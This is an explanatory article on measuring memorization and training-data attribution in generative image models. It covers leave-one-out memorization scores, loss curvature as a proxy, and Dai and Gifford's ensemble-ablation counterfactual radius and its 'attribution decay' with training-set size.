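$$M_i=\log P(x_i\mid D)-\log P(x_i\mid D\setminus\{x_i\})$$

Here $P$ is the probability density a model assigns to the image, averaged over repeated training runs. A score of 0 means that training on the image made no difference to $P$, and a score of 10 means that it made the image $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely.

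Training a new model without each image in turn would take too long, so the researchers randomly divided the data into ten parts and trained ten variational autoencoders, each with a different part left out. They did this for ten random divisions, which produced 100 models. Each image was in the training set for 90 of them and missing for the other ten.

The median score on CIFAR-10 was 97, which corresponds to an enormous factor for the whole image. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the factor averages only about 1.03 per value. The researchers have no general rule for how high a score must be to cause concern, and they warn that scores from different datasets may not be comparable.

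Highly memorized images did not always look unusual or receive unusual probabilities from the models. Among celebrity portraits, more than half of the images with the top 5% of memorization scores had probabilities in the central 90% of the range when they were in the training set. One image of a handwritten digit had a log probability of −178 when it was left out of the training set and −97 when it was included, which was about average for that digit. High memorization scores appeared before the model's errors on training and test images began to diverge, so stopping training at that point would not have prevented them.

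### Why nearest neighbours can give another answer

Van den Burg and Williams give two reasons not to rely on comparing samples with their nearest training images. A comparison based on pixel distance can miss a copy that has been shifted by a few pixels, and finding no copies in a small set of samples does not rule out memorization.

They also compared their score with a nearest-neighbour measure on celebrity portraits. They divided each training image's distance to the closest held-out image by its distance to the closest generated sample. A ratio above 1 means a generated sample was closer to the training image than any held-out image was. The ratio was not strongly related to the memorization score, and they recommend the score for judging individual images.

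Nearest-neighbour tests could still be good at finding copies despite the weak relationship, because the memorization score compares two probabilities that may both be tiny. If including an image in training raises its chance of being generated from one in $10^{40}$ to one in $10^{20}$, its score is 46, but the model will almost certainly never generate a copy.

The score may be near zero for a duplicated image even if the model generates it constantly, because a model trained without one copy can still learn the picture from the other. Van den Burg and Williams deliberately set duplication aside and studied images from parts of the data with few examples. Their score can therefore supplement a count of copies but cannot replace it.

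### Curvature as a cheaper signal

In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, the researchers measure how sharply the model's denoising error $\ell$ bends as the image $x$ changes:

$$\text{Curv}(x)=\|\nabla_x^2\,\ell(x)\|_F^2$$

The experiments used models trained on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet pictures and on 128 or 10,240 portraits. Averaged over all training images, curvature rose with the memorization ratio. But the curvature of a single image did not predict how often the model copied it.

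For single images, they use almost the same leave-one-out definition as Van den Burg and Williams and relate it to the change in denoising error $\Delta_i$ when image $i$ joins the training set. Under several assumptions, and leaving out terms that become small when the model overfits, they show that

$$|\Delta_i|\le C+\tfrac{3}{2}\kappa_i d_i^2+\tfrac{2\rho}{3}d_i^3$$

where $\kappa_i$ is the curvature at the image for a model trained without it, $d_i$ is the distance to the nearest other training image, and $\rho$ limits how quickly the curvature can change. If another training image is very close, the model can already denoise this one well, so adding it should change little. The constant $C$ weakens the result because it can grow with the size of the training set. The researchers themselves call the bound "a plausibility argument".

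When the ten most memorized images were removed from sets of 128 and 1,024 and the models were retrained, the curvature roughly followed the change in error for much of training but diverged from it late in training. Computing $\kappa_i$ also requires a model trained without the image, so using the bound still requires retraining. Curvature takes less computation as a signal for the model as a whole, but the proposed warning, a peak in the gap between training and held-out curvature, came when copying was already heavy.

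### Removing images without retraining

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) avoid retraining by building the generator from several diffusion models and averaging their predictions at each denoising step. Each model is trained on a different part of the data. To remove an image, they switch off every model trained on it.

The parts have to overlap in such a way that removing one image does not remove another. Here is a small example with six images and four components:

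| Image | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| E | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| F | No | No | Yes | Yes |

To remove image A, researchers would switch off components 1 and 2. Components 3 and 4 were not trained on A, but together they were trained on all the other images. Any image can be removed this way without removing another, because each is assigned to the same number of components and no two have the same set. With 22 components and 11 per image, there are 705,432 possible sets. Most of the ensembles in an earlier version of the work, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), had 22 components.

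They generate a picture $y$ with the full ensemble, then generate it again from the same starting noise after each possible removal. If $y_i$ is the picture without unit $i$, the counterfactual radius is the largest change any single removal causes:

$$\text{CR}(y)=\max_i\,d(y,y_i)$$

A unit can be one image, all pictures of one person, or all works by one artist. Dai and Gifford measured $d$ both as Euclidean distance between pixels and as a difference in meaning, which they computed from OpenCLIP embeddings.

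### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public datasets. The average radius, calculated from 25 to 100 generated pictures per ensemble, fell as the training set grew. They call this attribution decay. It roughly followed a power law, which explained 85% of the variation for pixel distance and 59% for OpenCLIP. The decline is more notable because the radius is a maximum over removals, and when the units are single images, a larger training set gives more chances of a large change.

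The radius also fell when the units were people or artists. The artist result comes from only two ensembles, one trained on 1,336 artworks by 744 artists and the other on 50,000 artworks (by 2,108 artists, according to the earlier version). The two sets came from different collections, one of them made up of faces in art, so they differed in more than size.

The radius could decline simply because one image is a smaller share of a larger training set. To test this, Dai and Gifford divided sets of handwritten digits into 96 units, so that each removal took out about 1% of the data at every size, and the radius still fell as the sets grew. It also fell when they increased the training set from 10,627 portraits to 162,770 and kept the number of passes through the data the same, so less repetition of each image does not fully explain the decline either.

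Averaging the ensemble's components might dilute what each has memorized and so affect the result. Dai and Gifford therefore trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits. Two models used full sets of 256 and 1,024 images, and each of the others used one of these sets with one image left out. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. This supports the main finding, but only for small pictures and at most 1,024 training images.

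A radius of exactly zero is rare. Only 14 of 3,731 black-and-white digits stayed identical after every removal. For ordinary pictures, the claim that outputs are "often unattributable" depends on how small a change must be to count as negligible. The study does not set a limit and count how many pictures fall below it.

### Resemblance without dependence

Dai and Gifford also tested whether the training image closest to a sample had helped to produce it. They removed that image, or all the images in its unit, and generated the picture again. If the new picture still had the same nearest training image, the resemblance could not have depended on that image. They estimated the share of false attributions as

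$$\text{FAR}=\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

where $p_1$ is how often the nearest image stays the same after its own removal, and $p_2$ is how often it stays the same after the removal of a random other unit. If these are 60% and 80%, the estimated rate is 75%. In two series of 62 ensembles, trained on digits and on pictures of clothing, the rate rose almost steadily with the size of the training set.

A picture from the model trained on 1,336 artworks was closest to *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. It changed considerably when Dai and Gifford removed Campin's works. A picture from the model trained on 50,000 artworks was closest to Thomas Jones's *View of Castel Gandolfo*, and it hardly changed when they removed Jones's works.

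A model can learn how a landscape or a digit usually looks from many examples, so an output may happen to be close to a training image that the model did not need to produce it. But every output has a nearest training image, even if the two look quite different. A high rate of false attribution therefore does not mean that near-exact copies are usually coincidences.

### When near-duplicates remain

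Near-duplicates allow even an exact copy to pass the removal test. Suppose a training set contains $m$ copies of a picture, and that for some noisy image each copy has as much weight in the optimal denoiser as all the other training images combined. The picture's total weight is then

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

When a picture has a single copy in the training set, removing it lowers the picture's weight from 50% to zero. When there are 100 copies, removing one lowers the weight only from 99.01% to 99.00%, so the output depends heavily on the picture but hardly at all on any one copy. Most of the images that Carlini, Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates, so removing one copy of such an image would probably have changed little.

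This matters because Dai and Gifford suggest generating pictures until one has a low radius, which would guarantee that it is unattributable. If the training set contained many copies of a photograph, a near-exact reproduction of it could pass that filter. Treating all near-duplicates as one unit would solve the problem, provided someone can find them. Dai and Gifford suspect that redundancy in the data causes attribution decay, and that removing duplicates might make outputs easier to attribute.

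Removing all of an artist's works may not stop a model from imitating them either. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asked Dai whether a model could still imitate David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if its training set contained none of Hockney's works. Dai called the case speculative but said the model could if traces of the painting remained. Parodies and photographs showing the painting would count as other people's images in the test, although they would reproduce its composition.

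### What the results leave open for larger models

Dai and Gifford conclude that attribution to a single image, person or artist is practically impossible for today's image generators. This is an extrapolation, because their largest training set was about a thousandth the size of Stable Diffusion's, by Carlini, Nasr and colleagues' count. In an earlier version, they extended the trend to 100 million images and predicted changes too small to see, but web-scale collections contain far more duplication than most research datasets.

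The averages also provide little information about rare copies. If 1% of a model's outputs depended strongly on one training image, a test of 100 outputs would include no such outputs 37% of the time. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that large models sometimes produce near-identical copies and that an individual output may still be attributable.

The results also do not rule out dependence on larger groups of images. *GUDA* estimates the effect of removing a whole group, such as an artistic style, by briefly training the existing model further instead of retraining from scratch. This takes less computation, but it only approximates a model trained without the group.

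According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), it is not yet known whether attribution decay occurs in large language models. The article quotes law professor James Grimmelmann, who expects attribution to fail for the models that matter and thinks courts will need other ways to assess copying.
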